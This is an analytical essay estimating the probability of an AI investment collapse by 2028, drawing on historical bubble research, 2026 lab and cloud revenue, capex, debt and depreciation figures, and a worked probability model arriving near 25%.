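One of these signs, the percentage of firms issuing shares, is useful to a forecaster but far from conclusive. If that percentage follows a bell curve in each group, more than 28% of firms were issuing shares in about 13 of the 21 industries that crashed and 6 of the 19 that did not. By this rough calculation, an industry above 28% had a 68% chance of crashing and one below it had a 38% chance, compared with 53% for all 40. Multiplying together the adjustments for several signs would exaggerate the risk, because the signs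 tend to appear together.

### Goldfarb and Kirsch's four factors

Goldfarb and Kirsch, who teach management at the University of Maryland, used other scholars' lists to choose 58 major innovations from 1850 to 1970 and examined which had led to speculation. They finalized their theory before testing it on 30 more recent technologies, including the internet and laparoscopic surgery.

They found that four factors make a bubble more likely. The first is uncertainty about how anyone will make money. In the early 1920s, nobody knew whether the profits from radio would go to broadcasters, to the makers of radio sets or to the makers of broadcasting equipment, so investors could find a reason to buy shares in all of them. The second is "pure plays", companies whose fortunes depend on a single technology and whose shares people can buy. The third is a compelling story that leads many investors to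 the same belief. Human flight made a better story than Bakelite, the first synthetic plastic. The fourth is a supply of novice investors, who are more likely to believe such stories. Venture capitalists with under five years' experience made 10% of venture investments in the early 1990s, and new entrants made 40% in 2000.

Electric arc lighting led to a stock bubble in London but not in Cleveland. Charles Brush lit a square in Cleveland with arc lamps in 1879, and his lights amazed people in both cities. In Cleveland, rich local businessmen owned the shares and rarely traded them. In London, small investors could buy shares in small companies and had up to two weeks to pay. British electrical companies registered £9 million of capital in the first five months of 1882, and that May, shares in the main Brush company lost £600,000 in value in three days.

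The sample also includes important inventions that set off no speculation. Insulin saved many children's lives, but Goldfarb and Kirsch found no speculative activity around it. Few ordinary people could have speculated on the telephone at first. Goldfarb and Kirsch report that even the "small" investors in Bell's company in 1879 held shares worth about three times an average worker's yearly pay.

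The framework has two weaknesses as a forecasting tool. Goldfarb and Kirsch use "bubble" only for a boom and bust that comes with novice investors and a clear story, so two of their four factors are partly built into the definition. They also write that no factor is necessary, but argue elsewhere that a bubble cannot form without uncertainty or without shares to buy. A share price bubble does require shares, but investment can collapse without such a bubble, as it did when governments or private backers provided the money.

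In October 2025 the journalist Brian Merchant applied the framework to AI for WIRED, in *AI Is the Bubble to Burst Them All*, after talking to both Goldfarb and Kirsch. AI scored 8 on a scale from 0 to 8. To turn that score into a probability, a forecaster would need to know how many technologies with top scores crashed, and Goldfarb and Kirsch discuss several that should have had bubbles under their theory but did not. Because AI already had the maximum score, the scale also cannot register new warning signs. When Merchant wrote, the public could not buy shares in OpenAI or Anthropic. Anthropic's flotation, which Landymore (2026) describes in *Economists Are Hyperventilating Over the AI Bubble*, has since given small investors an obvious pure play.

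### Why debt makes the aftermath worse

Suppose a company builds a network for $100 million and the network's value then falls to $60 million. If shareholders paid for all of it, they have lost $40 million, but the company owes nothing and can keep operating. If the company borrowed $80 million of the cost, it cannot repay its lenders in full, and they lose at least $20 million. They may then lend less to everyone, including businesses unconnected to the boom.

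Evidence from whole economies fits this account. Equitable Growth's *Debt, equity, and differences among financial bubbles* summarises research by the economists Òscar Jordà, Moritz Schularick and Alan Taylor, who studied 17 countries over about 140 years. They found no measurable difference between ordinary recessions and those that followed share price bubbles without heavy borrowing. Recessions were deeper and recoveries slower when borrowing had funded the bubble. Debt-funded housing bubbles did the most damage, and economies took five years on average to recover fully.

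These results concern the whole economy, and debt seems to matter less for how far investment in the technology falls. Investment fell by about two thirds on average, both in collapses with heavy borrowing and in those with little. Debt probably has more effect on how fast investment falls, as it may have for American railroads in 1873. Heavy borrowing is therefore a reason to expect a collapse to be faster and do wider damage, but only a weak reason to expect a collapse at all. The same is probably true of supplier finance, a form of borrowing that spreads the losses to the companies selling the equipment.

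### Why no sign gives the date

Goldfarb told Maryland Today, in *Exploring Bubble Trouble*, that bubbles burst when investors learn something that makes the story behind them untenable. For online shops, this happened in the Christmas season of 1999, when some firms discovered how hard it was to deliver goods profitably. Nobody could have known the results in advance, and better results might have kept the boom going. The collapse is also unpredictable in Pastor and Veronesi's model of rational investors, where bubbles are largest for the most uncertain technologies.

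Warning signs can also last for years. In the same interview, published with the book in 2019, Goldfarb said a bubble was "certainly" forming in machine learning, and gave self-driving cars as an example. Funding for self-driving startups did not collapse until about three years later, and AI as a whole attracted far more money after his warning than before it. He also thought Tesla was overvalued, but its shares rose roughly tenfold in the next two years.

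The share price studies have the same difficulty. German technology shares met the test for a run-up in March 1998, 23 months before they peaked, while a run-up in Switzerland first met it at the peak. Greenwood and colleagues found that investors who used the signs to leave a booming industry could beat the market over two years or more, but almost never over one. Waiting for prices to start falling doesn't solve the problem either, because 17 of the 21 American crashes included a single month in which shares lost at least 20%.

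A late surge in prices or a rush of share issues can therefore justify a higher estimate of the chance of a crash over several years, but it can't be used to predict the year. The sign that comes closest to timing a fall in investment is a drop in new commitments, such as the drop in British railway approvals in 1847. The collapse had already begun by then, so a forecaster watching approvals would only have noticed it sooner than one watching spending.

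## How AI investment stands on those warning signs

At the end of 2026, AI clearly shows four of the six signs. Its abilities have not levelled off, and the evidence on capital costs is mixed. The gap between revenue and spending is still large, but it has narrowed faster than the sceptics of 2025 thought possible.

### How far revenue has caught up

In *Global Crossing Is Reborn…* (2025), the investor Harris Kupperman, writing as Kuppy, estimated how much AI revenue would justify that year's spending on data centers. He put the spending at $400 billion and assumed that a data center lasts ten years on average, so depreciation, the yearly loss of value as equipment ages, would be $40 billion. If a quarter of revenue was left after running costs, covering that depreciation would take $160 billion of revenue a year. AI revenue at the time was $15–20 billion, and Kupperman concluded that it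 could never grow enough to justify the spending.

People in the industry then persuaded him that AI data centers become obsolete within three to five years, so in *An AI Addendum* he raised the break-even figure to $320–480 billion. (His own method gives $320 billion for a five-year life and $533 billion for a three-year life.) He also disclosed that his funds had bet against AI.

OpenAI and Anthropic together now take in about $131 billion a year, at least six times what Kupperman counted for the whole industry. Their combined revenue is 82% of his first estimate and 41% of the lower end of his second. Anthropic's share was $81 billion at the end of October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). A month later, OpenAI's was roughly $50 billion, according to Forlini's *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after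 GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (2026).

Both figures are run rates, which scale revenue from a short recent period up to a full year and so overstate what a growing company has earned. Anthropic's revenue for the whole third quarter, multiplied by four, comes to $68 billion. OpenAI would not tell Forlini how it calculates its figure.

| Business | Latest revenue | Growth | Operating profit or loss in the quarter |
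|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About $50 billion a year | 50% in the third quarter, then none for two months | −$13.5 billion |
| Anthropic | $17.0 billion in the quarter | 47% in the quarter, about twelvefold in a year | −$0.6 billion |
| Amazon's cloud | $46.0 billion in the quarter | 39% in a year | $17.8 billion |
| Microsoft's Azure | $33.2 billion in the quarter | 48% in a year | Not given |
| Google Cloud | $30.7 billion in the quarter | 103% in a year | $11.1 billion |

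Growth has slowed at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's revenue had risen 144% in the second quarter (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*), and the company told investors that growth could slow sharply (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*). OpenAI is about 20% below its plan. One good quarter could reverse that, but OpenAI plans its spending years ahead on the assumption of fast growth.

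The cloud businesses are growing faster. Amazon's grew at its fastest rate in nearly five years, according to *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026), a Chinese review of the companies' results. The three clouds together took in $110 billion in the third quarter, up from about $71 billion a year earlier. Even if AI caused the entire increase, that would be only $157 billion a year. Some of that money came from OpenAI and Anthropic, so adding it to the labs' revenue would count that part twice.

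Spending on AI data centers in 2025 was over 20 times AI revenue, by Kupperman's figures. *Tracking Trillions* (Lee and Greenbaum, 2026), a Goldman Sachs study, puts industry-wide AI capex at $765 billion in 2026, about six times what the two labs now earn. American telecom investment collapsed after reaching nearly five times the revenue of internet services in 2000, but Alphabet's capex did not collapse after reaching over four times its cloud revenue in 2018. Whether revenue can catch up before the equipment wears out matters more than the ratio.

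### What one year of spending has to earn

A break-even sum needs four numbers: the amount spent, how long the equipment lasts, the margin (the part of revenue left after running costs but before paying for the equipment), and the return that investors require. The revenue needed each year is then

(yearly cost of the equipment + yearly cost of the buildings) ÷ margin.

Alphabet puts about 65% of its technical infrastructure spending into servers and networking and the rest into data centers, according to the company's remarks in Fitzgerald. The same split of $765 billion would be $497 billion for equipment and $268 billion for buildings. Companies usually spread the cost of a building over about 20 years, which would come to $13 billion a year. The equipment would cost $83 billion a year if it lasts six years, or $166 billion if it lasts three.

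Those sums only recover the original investment. To earn a 10% return as well, the owner needs equal yearly payments that repay the cost with interest, as on a mortgage. The total yearly cost then rises from $96 billion to $146 billion if the chips last six years, and from $179 billion to $231 billion if they last three.

| Yearly revenue needed to pay for 2026 spending | Chips last six years | Chips last three years |
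|---|---|---|
| 50% margin, money back only | $190 billion | $360 billion |
| 50% margin, 10% return | $290 billion | $460 billion |
| 25% margin, money back only | $390 billion | $720 billion |
| 25% margin, 10% return | $580 billion | $930 billion |

Kupperman called his 25% margin a guess, and it looks low for a cloud business, since Google Cloud keeps 36% of its revenue even after paying for its equipment. But 25% may be more accurate for the industry as a whole, because the labs also have to use their revenue to pay researchers and train new models.

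The two labs' $131 billion is below every figure in the table, which covers only one year's spending. Adding Kupperman's $400 billion for 2025 would raise each figure by about half. But much of the equipment bought in 2026 is not yet running, and revenue is still growing. If the labs' revenue has to reach $460 billion, they would get there in about ten months at the rate Anthropic grew in the third quarter. At 40% a year, roughly the growth of Amazon's cloud, they would need almost four years, and chips that last three years would be worthless by then.

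Banks and consultants have published similar or larger break-even figures. J.P. Morgan estimates that the industry needs $650 billion of new yearly revenue for a 10% return, according to Anomaly Investments' *This Obviously is an AI Bubble. The Math Says So*. The consulting firm Bain calculates that AI must earn $2 trillion a year by 2030, and *AI Capex Arms Race* notes that even Bain's most aggressive scenario reaches only $1.2 trillion. Bain's figure assumes that companies keep raising their spending until then. If revenue disappointed, they would probably spend less, and that drop could itself be the funding collapse.

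### How long the chips last

If chips last three years instead of six, the revenue needed for a 10% return rises by 59%. Raising the required return from 10% to 12% with six-year chips adds only about 8%. This is why people who argue about whether AI is a bubble spend a lot of time on depreciation.

Alphabet generally writes off its servers over six years. In 2025, Amazon cut the period for some of its own servers from six years to five. The choice of period affects reported profit but not the cash a company pays for a chip. If the equipment bought in 2026 lasts only three years, six-year accounting overstates the industry's profits by $83 billion a year until the companies write off the difference.

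Lee and Greenbaum find that rents for Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips, which went on sale in 2020 and 2022, are still high enough to suggest useful lives of five to six years or more. Companies can train their newest models on new chips and use the old ones for less demanding work. But Lee and Greenbaum also say the rents may be high only because computing power is so scarce. If a funding collapse ended the shortage, old chips would lose much of their value when their owners most needed the income.

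Because chips are short-lived, companies must also spend heavily just to offset the ageing of their existing equipment. Research Affiliates' *When Will AI Be Both Powerful and Profitable?* starts from $650 billion of capital spending in 2026. If chips earn most of their return in their first three years, only about $215 billion of that adds to the industry's stock of equipment, and the rest offsets ageing.

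### Where the missing cash comes from

Amazon, Alphabet and Meta each spent more on capex in the third quarter than their operations generated in cash. Free cash flow was −$33.5 billion at Amazon, −$9.1 billion at Alphabet and −$2.1 billion at Meta. Microsoft's was $18.6 billion, although late deliveries had held down its spending. Part of Alphabet's shortfall came from a $5.2 billion European fine and from stocking up on the AI chips it sells to other companies. But the rating agency S&P expects a group of six large builders, including these four, to have negative cash flow in both 2026 and 2027, and expects cash flow to recover only in 2029.

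None of the four companies is close to running out of money. *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* (Phillips, 2026) reports that Meta has over $82 billion in cash and investments it could sell, but concludes that the boom now depends on investors' willingness to pay for it. That dependence makes these companies more like the American railroads of the 1870s than they were two years ago. Their older businesses may also become less dependable. Google's search revenue grew 12% in the third quarter, down from 19% in the first, and some investors fear that AI is taking its customers, according to Gerut.

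Large cloud companies had already raised more than $300 billion of debt in 2026, according to a post by IEEE ComSoc, an engineers' society, that cites Bank of America. They raised $136 billion in all of 2025. They have also committed to payments that do not yet count as debt. At the end of September, Alphabet had committed to $924 billion of future purchases and had another $152 billion of obligations, including leases that had not yet begun. Meta owns 20% of two data center projects, in Louisiana and Texas, that should cost $41 billion, and will rent them starting in 2028 and 2029.

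Companies are selling shares on a similar scale. Alphabet sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes in the third quarter, according to Rijo, and Meta is creating a new class of shares that would let it raise money without weakening Mark Zuckerberg's control. On 17 November, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) described an offering of 825 million shares at $70–78 each. Anthropic had raised the value of the offering by about a third by the time trading began two days later.

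Investors have been less willing to fund weaker companies. The Australian data center company Firmus withdrew its planned stock market listing in October. *Can soaring AI avoid a crash landing?* (Mathis, 2026) quotes a JPMorgan strategist as saying that markets have begun to distinguish between companies and between their ways of raising money. The news site Axios called this a "rational exuberance phase", but it could equally be the start of a collapse, since the most indebted companies are usually the first to lose their funding.

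Borrowing costs vary just as widely. PREA, an American association for pension funds that invest in property, reports that investors treated a $27 billion bond for Meta's Louisiana data center almost like government debt. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips and gets 70% of its revenue from two customers, borrowed at 14–17%. Lenders who charge that much see a serious risk that CoreWeave will default, but its rates are not evidence that borrowing is becoming more expensive for the companies that do most of the building.

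Ruchir Sharma, chairman of the investment firm Rockefeller International, argues that bond investors could end the AI boom. His essay appeared in Foreign Affairs in October 2026 and in Chinese as 虎嗅网's *谁会刺破AI泡沫？* (2026). The American government runs a deficit of over 6% of national output. Sharma estimates that this deficit accounts for more than half of company profits, because much of the extra spending ends up as business income. He also thinks interest rates are far below what past practice would imply. If investors become less willing to fund government borrowing and demand higher rates, AI companies will have to pay more to borrow too, at a time when he expects leases and similar hidden debts to add about $3 trillion over ten years.

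Sharma describes a plausible way for money to become scarce, but it has not happened yet. A rise of two percentage points in interest rates would also barely change the break-even sum. Higher rates would do more damage by cutting off credit to companies such as CoreWeave, which need new loans to keep going, and by lowering the share prices at which Alphabet and Anthropic can raise money.

### Suppliers that pay their own customers

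Nvidia, OpenAI and the cloud companies buy from and own parts of one another. In September 2025 Nvidia said it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI installed Nvidia's systems, and in February 2026 it invested $30 billion. Microsoft owns roughly a quarter of OpenAI, which agreed in October 2025 to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Amazon and Alphabet own stakes in Anthropic and sell it computing power. Anthropic's commitment to Google's cloud alone is $121.3 billion, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

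These deals make some sales look safer than they are. According to dasTECHNO's *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (2026), OpenAI paid Microsoft $10 billion in the third quarter, about 11% of Microsoft's revenue. OpenAI lost more than that in the quarter, so its investors were in effect paying the bill. Microsoft's customers have signed contracts for another $677 billion, 73% more than a year ago. OpenAI's $250 billion promise could account for over a third of that, and it depends on OpenAI's ability to keep raising money.

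Kupperman compares the arrangements with those of Lucent and another telecom supplier, Nortel. Brattle's *Risk Disclosure Lessons for AI Cos. From Dot Com Era* (2026) makes a similar comparison and warns that circular financing and deals between related companies could expose AI companies to claims that they misled investors. Nvidia is better protected than Lucent was. Its gross margin on data center chips is roughly 75%, so when it invests $10 billion in a lab that spends the money on Nvidia chips, supplying those chips costs it only about $2.5 billion. It also mostly buys shares in its customers, which they do not have to repay, whereas Lucent's loans could push a struggling customer into bankruptcy.

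The circular deals cannot explain most of Anthropic's growth. More than 11,900 customers each paid the company at least $100,000 over the past year, and about 250 of them paid over $10 million. Its net revenue retention is about 900%, which means that customers from a year ago now spend around nine times as much. Some of these customers may be startups that depend on venture capital, but lending to customers, as Lucent did, would not produce so many large accounts.

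### Capability, adoption and profits

In the summer of 2025, many people thought AI was reaching a plateau. OpenAI's GPT-5 had disappointed some of its users, and the computer scientist Cal Newport asked in The New Yorker whether AI would get much better. Kupperman complained that AI couldn't even count to seven. He expected AI doctors and lawyers eventually, but long after the chips being installed at the time had become obsolete.

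AI progress did not plateau. By November 2026, Anthropic was warning investors that its next models might "imminently" meet its safety policy's threshold for dramatically faster progress caused by AI. A company selling shares has reasons to sound impressive, but it can also be sued for misleading buyers in a prospectus. That same month, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts to earlier dates. Customers are also paying far more for the models than they did a year ago.

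OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6.2, sold poorly after several early testers criticised it. One of them preferred Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for coding, and Google's new Neon model has been gaining users. A single lab can therefore disappoint its customers even when AI as a whole has not plateaued. The effect on OpenAI's investors is much the same as if it had, though, and they might cut its funding while the technology continues to improve.

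By Sharma's figures, about 30% of Americans use AI less than four years after the release of ChatGPT, five times the share that used smartphones, the internet or electricity at the same stage. He notes that AI had an advantage because most people already owned a device that could run it. Despite this fast adoption, he expects productivity gains to take decades to appear, and companies that see little gain may stop raising their AI budgets.

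Profits are concentrated among the companies that sell to the labs. Nvidia's gross margin is 75%, and Google Cloud's operating margin is 36%. Anthropic's operating margin was 15% in the third quarter, and that excludes the cost of staff shares and charitable donations. OpenAI spent about two dollars for every dollar it earned. Competition is one reason the labs' margins are low. Price cuts and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million of revenue between the second and third quarters, and Chinese companies sell nearly equivalent models at lower prices. Better models may therefore bring in more customers without making the labs profitable. The labs would then still need investors' money to pay chipmakers and cloud providers.

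### Whether the spending is sound

Optimists can point to a shortage of computing power. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter on compute rented at short notice, which it said "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its long contracts. If companies had built too much, owners of idle chips would be offering them cheaply, as owners of idle fibre did after the telecom boom. The late deliveries at Microsoft also suggest a shortage. The company spent $45.2 billion on capex in the third quarter, below its forecast of at least $50 billion (Bishop 2026, *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B*).

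Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, expects the company's cloud business to grow more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, and says of the cost, "We can fund this plan". The technology analyst Luke Lango says Alphabet's problem is how to pay for construction, not a lack of customers.

But investors' money is part of the reason compute is scarce. OpenAI and Anthropic rent compute to train future models as well as to serve paying customers, and OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion this year. If investors stopped covering its losses, it would have to rent less, and chips that are scarce today could quickly become plentiful. High compute prices are good evidence that nobody has overbuilt so far, but much weaker evidence about 2028, when the data centers that companies are ordering now will open.

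The companies most exposed to such a change own data centers but have no large business of their own to fill them. In Fortune (2025), the venture capitalist Alex Davis called them "speculative landlords" and said he would rather back companies that use the data centers they own. Their losses could spread. *New Analysis Finds Signs the AI Bubble Is About to Blow* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a report by the think tank Open Markets, which finds that financiers are repackaging data center debt and selling it to pension funds and universities, much as they did with risky mortgages before 2008. Share prices are another weakness. John Higgins of Capital Economics thinks AI is in the late stages of a bubble, according to CBS News (*The AI bubble is leaking air, some economists say. Should investors worry?*). One of his colleagues told CBS News that the earnings growth investors expect from leading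 AI companies looks stretched compared with the growth of the economy.

Current demand supports the optimists, but the sceptics have the better argument about how long investors must keep paying before revenue covers the cost. How long that takes depends mostly on how fast AI revenue grows over the next two years. OpenAI and Anthropic can probably both fund themselves for those two years. According to Forlini's source, OpenAI has $130 billion, enough for nearly three years at its present rate of loss. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit even before its flotation. But it has also promised to spend $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, or about $108 billion a year, which is a third more than its present revenue.

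Of the earlier booms, AI now most resembles American telecoms in 2000. Both combined a revenue gap, heavy borrowing, supplier finance and a rush of share issues while the technology kept improving. The main reason to hope for a different outcome is that the largest AI builders are far more profitable than the new fibre companies were.

| Warning sign | Verdict | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
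|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue gap | Present | AI capex is about six times the two labs' revenue, and OpenAI's growth has stalled | The ratio was over 20 in 2025, and cloud growth is speeding up |
| Rising capital costs | Unclear | CoreWeave borrowed at 14–17%, and investors are turning away some weaker companies | Meta's data center bond was priced almost like government debt |
| Capability plateau | Absent | GPT-6.2 disappointed its users | Rival models are improving, and customers are paying much more for AI |
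| Heavy borrowing | Present | Large cloud companies' new debt has more than doubled since 2025 | The largest borrowers have profitable older businesses |
| Supplier finance | Present | Nvidia and the cloud companies own stakes in labs that buy from them | Anthropic has thousands of large outside customers |
| Rush of share issues | Present | Alphabet and Anthropic have sold shares on a record scale | Firmus withdrew its flotation, and OpenAI is struggling to raise $20 billion |

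## Estimating the probability of an AI funding collapse

A forecaster can estimate the probability from three numbers: the chance that AI shares crash, the chance that yearly investment then falls by at least 30%, and the chance that investment falls that far without a crash. Two centuries of share prices help estimate the first number, but there are only a handful of cases for estimating the other two, so most of the uncertainty is in those.

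### Which AI shares have had a run-up

Greenwood and colleagues' crash rates of 20%, 53% and 80% apply to industries whose shares have risen 50%, 100% or 150% in two years and beaten the market by as many percentage points. Among AI-exposed industries, only chipmakers clearly qualify. Their main share index, the PHLX Semiconductor Index, stood at about 5,500 in June 2024 and set a record on 22 June 2026, as 王 reports. By 19 October it was 24% below that high, according to Landoni and Wang's *AI Bubble* (2025). Combined with the closing levels in EconoTimes' *PHLX Semiconductor Index Rises 1.6%, Still 14.4% Below Oct. 6 Close* (2026), that fall implies a record of about 14,900. The index had therefore risen about 170% in two years, while the S&P 500 rose perhaps 35–40%. That lead of roughly 130–135 points put chipmakers past the 125-point threshold, beyond which 16 of 21 industries crashed,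 but short of the 150-point one.

Greenwood and colleagues weight companies by full market value, which would give Nvidia more influence than it has in this index. Nvidia's shares rose about eightfold in the two years to June 2024, so with that weighting chipmakers probably first qualified then. If so, they got through one two-year window without crashing and kept rising, much as health care shares did in the 1970s.

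The share prices of the companies that buy the chips have risen much less. The Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by large technology firms, gained about 30% in the two years to December 2026, while the S&P 500 gained about 22%. The University of Barcelona's *There is an artificial intelligence bubble* compares rises since the start of 2023: thirteen-fold for Nvidia, 3.2-fold for Alphabet, 2.1-fold for Microsoft and 1.8-fold for the S&P 500. Alphabet may have passed one of the lower thresholds. For the group as a whole, the 14% crash rate of ordinary periods is a better starting point than 53%.

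Chip shares are already part of the way to a 40% crash. They fell more than 10% in both October and November, which had not happened since 2008 (Ehsan, 2026, *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*). If the chip index began October near its 6 October close of 13,218, it ended November at 10,700 or lower, at least 28% below its record. Another fall of about a sixth would take it 40% below that record. Nvidia was 32% below its October high on 25 November (Morgan, 2026, *Nvidia Falls 32% in Nvidia Share Price Sell-off After Oct. 6 Peak*). It dropped a further 7.6% during trading on 4 December, which the Associated Press linked to doubts about AI profits (Ivanov, 2026, *Nasdaq 100 falls 2.2% as Nvidia drops 7.6% on AI profit doubts*).

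Falls of this size are fairly common for chipmakers, though. 王 counts six falls of more than 20% in the ten years to July 2026. Yearly investment by the big technology firms never fell by 30% in that time.

### Multiplying through

The three numbers combine as follows, where c is the chance of a share price crash within two years, i is the chance that investment falls by at least 30% if there is a crash, and n is the chance that it falls that far if there isn't:

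P = c × i + (1 − c) × n

If c is 45%, i is 50% and n is 5%, the chance of a funding collapse over two years is 0.45 × 0.50 + 0.55 × 0.05, or about 25%. This is equivalent to a constant risk of about 13% a year.

These inputs are illustrative, but each has some support. The 45% figure is close to the 43% of past run-ups in new technology that ended in a crash, and it lies between the rates the record suggests for chipmakers and for their customers.

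The 50% estimate is a compromise between very few cases, which had different outcomes. According to EconoFact, technology booms have ended in a collapse of investment "to more normal levels", and British railways and American telecoms both fit that pattern. But people remember those booms because they ended badly. In 2022, the Magnificent 7 lost almost half their value, yet investment rose.

The 5% covers construction bans, power shortages, cheaper chips and anything else that could cut spending while investors are still willing to fund it. It shouldn't be zero, because this kind of decline may have happened before. American railroad building was already falling before the panic of 1873.

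| Input | Plausible range | Resulting chance of a collapse in two years |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a crash (c) | 25% to 65% | 16% to 34% |
| Chance that investment falls after a crash (i) | 20% to 80% | 12% to 39% |
| Chance that investment falls without a crash (n) | 2% to 12% | 24% to 29% |

The chance that investment falls after a crash matters most to the estimate, because the evidence leaves it with the widest range of plausible values. A one-percentage-point change in n has a slightly larger effect, but few people would put n above 12%. A forecaster would learn more by asking what Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft would do after a crash in AI shares than by asking whether one will happen, which is the subject of most public argument.

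The choice of which shares to use in defining a crash barely affects the result, provided c, i and n all use the same definition. A crash in chipmakers' shares is quite likely but would not necessarily stop anyone buying chips. If c is 70%, i is 30% and n is 5%, the result is 23%. A crash in the shares of the companies that pay for data centers is less likely but much more likely to cause a funding collapse if it happens. If c is 20%, i is 75% and n is 8% (higher because a crash confined to chipmakers now counts as no crash), the result is 21%. Combining the chipmakers' 70% with their customers' 75% would give 54%, which is far too high.

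One reason to estimate less than 25% is that investment can be slow to fall after a crash. In the telecom and British railway busts, it took two to four years to fall that far. If only half of the falls that follow a crash happen within the two years, i drops to 25% and the estimate to 14%.

The risk is probably lower in 2027 than in 2028, because the large companies have already planned and partly contracted their spending for 2027. A 25% chance of collapse over the two years could consist of a 5% chance in 2027 and a 21% chance in 2028 if there was no collapse in 2027. Only the 5% would matter for a forecast that very capable AI will arrive in 2027.

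The estimate can be checked without using share prices. The eight funding collapses scored earlier for warning signs came after booms that lasted about 33 years in total, and the three privately funded booms that survived lasted about 21. Eight collapses in 54 boom-years is a rate of about 15% a year, or 27% over two years. The agreement with 25% is partly luck, since the start date of each boom is a matter of judgement. The 27% figure is also probably too high, because quiet build-outs are easy to overlook.

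### Adjusting for warning signs

Four of the six warning signs are clearly present for AI: a revenue gap, heavy borrowing, supplier finance and a rush of share issues. They are not independent, because all four tend to appear when builders are spending new investors' money, so raising the probability once for each would overstate it. Suppose that each sign alone doubles the odds of a crash. Starting from a 53% chance, or odds of about 1.1 to 1, four doublings would give odds of 18 to 1, or 95%. If the signs are four symptoms of one condition, the odds should double only once, which gives 69%. A late surge in prices adds little for a forecaster who began with the 76% rate for rises above 125%, because that rate already reflects most of the surge.

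It helps to apply each sign only to the input it bears on. Share issues and soaring prices belong in the chance of a crash, because Greenwood and colleagues tested whether they predict crashes. Debt mostly affects how quickly investment falls afterwards. Companies had issued about $466 billion of AI-related debt in 2026 by October, compared with $101 billion in 2025, according to Financial Times figures that Landoni and Wang cite. This increase is a reason to expect investment to fall sooner after a crash than it did with the railways, and so to raise i for a two-year window. Local opposition to data centers belongs in n.

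Another of Greenwood and colleagues' signs is the price of the whole market, and the evidence on it conflicts. On 1 October 2026 the S&P 500 traded at 41 times its average earnings over the previous ten years, far above the average of 25 for the run-ups that crashed. But it traded at 19 times the next year's expected earnings, slightly below its five-year average, and Nvidia traded at about 18 times. The two measures differ because analysts expect profits far above those of the past decade. At Nvidia those profits come from AI spending, so its shares would look cheap relative to expected earnings right up to a funding collapse. The comparison with past earnings is therefore the better guide, although it is little help in predicting the timing.

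Small investors have also been borrowing to buy chip shares. 王 reports, citing a Goldman Sachs trader's note, that 1.2 million of them in South Korea, over 3% of the country's adults, received demands in July 2026 to top up or repay such loans. This should slightly raise the estimated probability of a crash, but it should not change the estimate of what Microsoft would do after one.

### The 97% chance of a bubble

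The most alarming published figure comes from economists at London Business School and the University of Cambridge, who put the probability that AI shares were in a bubble in September 2026 at up to 97%. They used language models to read about 796,000 articles from The Economist and found some 468,000 that discussed financial markets in substance, according to *Academics Say AI Bubble May Be Bursting at This Exact Moment* (Wilkins, 2026). The models scored each of these for specific signs of a bubble and for how intense the speculative stories were. *Studie uppskattar risken för AI-bubbla till 97 procent* (Techkoll, 2026) reports that the articles date from 1843 to 2013 and that the researchers compared them with 22 bubbles in ten countries.

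Three statistical methods then turned the scores into probabilities. One gave 97% and the other two gave about 40%, according to *AI Bubble Odds as High as 97%, Study Finds* (The Intellectualist, 2026). The methods used the same articles, so a gap this wide means the estimate depends heavily on the choice of method. For comparison, Wilkins says the index stood at 94% before the dot-com crash.

The researchers also found that financial journalists raise many false alarms. On average, the articles implied a 20% chance of a major crash within six months, but one followed only 5.7% of the time, according to 中财网's *AI股票9月泡沫概率高达97% 研报警示类似互联网泡沫* (2026). The index therefore measures whether warnings are stronger than usual. Marco Grotteria, one of the researchers, says that they are now.

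The index caught 74% of past bubble periods and reduced the error in forecasting the Nasdaq's return over the next year by 11%, a modest improvement that would shrink a typical error of 20 percentage points to about 18. The 74% is the share of bubble periods in which the index gave a warning, and the share of warnings that are correct could be much lower. If one period in ten is a bubble and the index also gives a warning in a tenth of the calm ones, only 45% of its warnings are correct. *研究：AI金融泡沫概率最高达97%* (2026), from the Russian state agency 俄罗斯卫星通讯社, reports that crashes followed whenever the index rose above 40–50%, which would mean very few false alarms at that level. Hindsight could explain part of that record, since a language model that has read about the dot-com crash may recognise an article from 1999 and score it with the crash in mind.

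Even a perfect index of this kind would not give the chance of a collapse by a date. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout*, set out a standard model in which a share's price is the sum of its fundamental value and a bubble. Investors will hold the bubble part only if they expect it to grow as fast as their other investments. Suppose they require a return r, and each year there is a probability p that the bubble bursts and leaves nothing. In the years when it survives, it must grow by

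(1 + r) ÷ (1 − p) − 1.

If investors require a 10% annual return (r) and a bubble has a 20% chance of losing all its value each year (p), its price must grow by about 38% a year while it lasts. Even if everyone were certain that they were in a bubble, it would still have an 80% chance of lasting another year.

The probability of a funding collapse also depends on how likely a bubble is to burst and how likely the burst is to cut investment. If half of such bubbles burst within two years and half of the bursts cut investment by 30%, the 97% probability of a bubble becomes a 24% probability of a funding collapse, and the 40% becomes 10%. Investment could also fall without a burst, which would add a few percentage points. The study's headline figure is thus roughly consistent with the 25% estimate, and its lower figures suggest a smaller risk. *New research suggests AI bubble bursting and to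 expect major market collapse* (Grotteria and Othen, 2026) therefore sounds more certain than the numbers justify.

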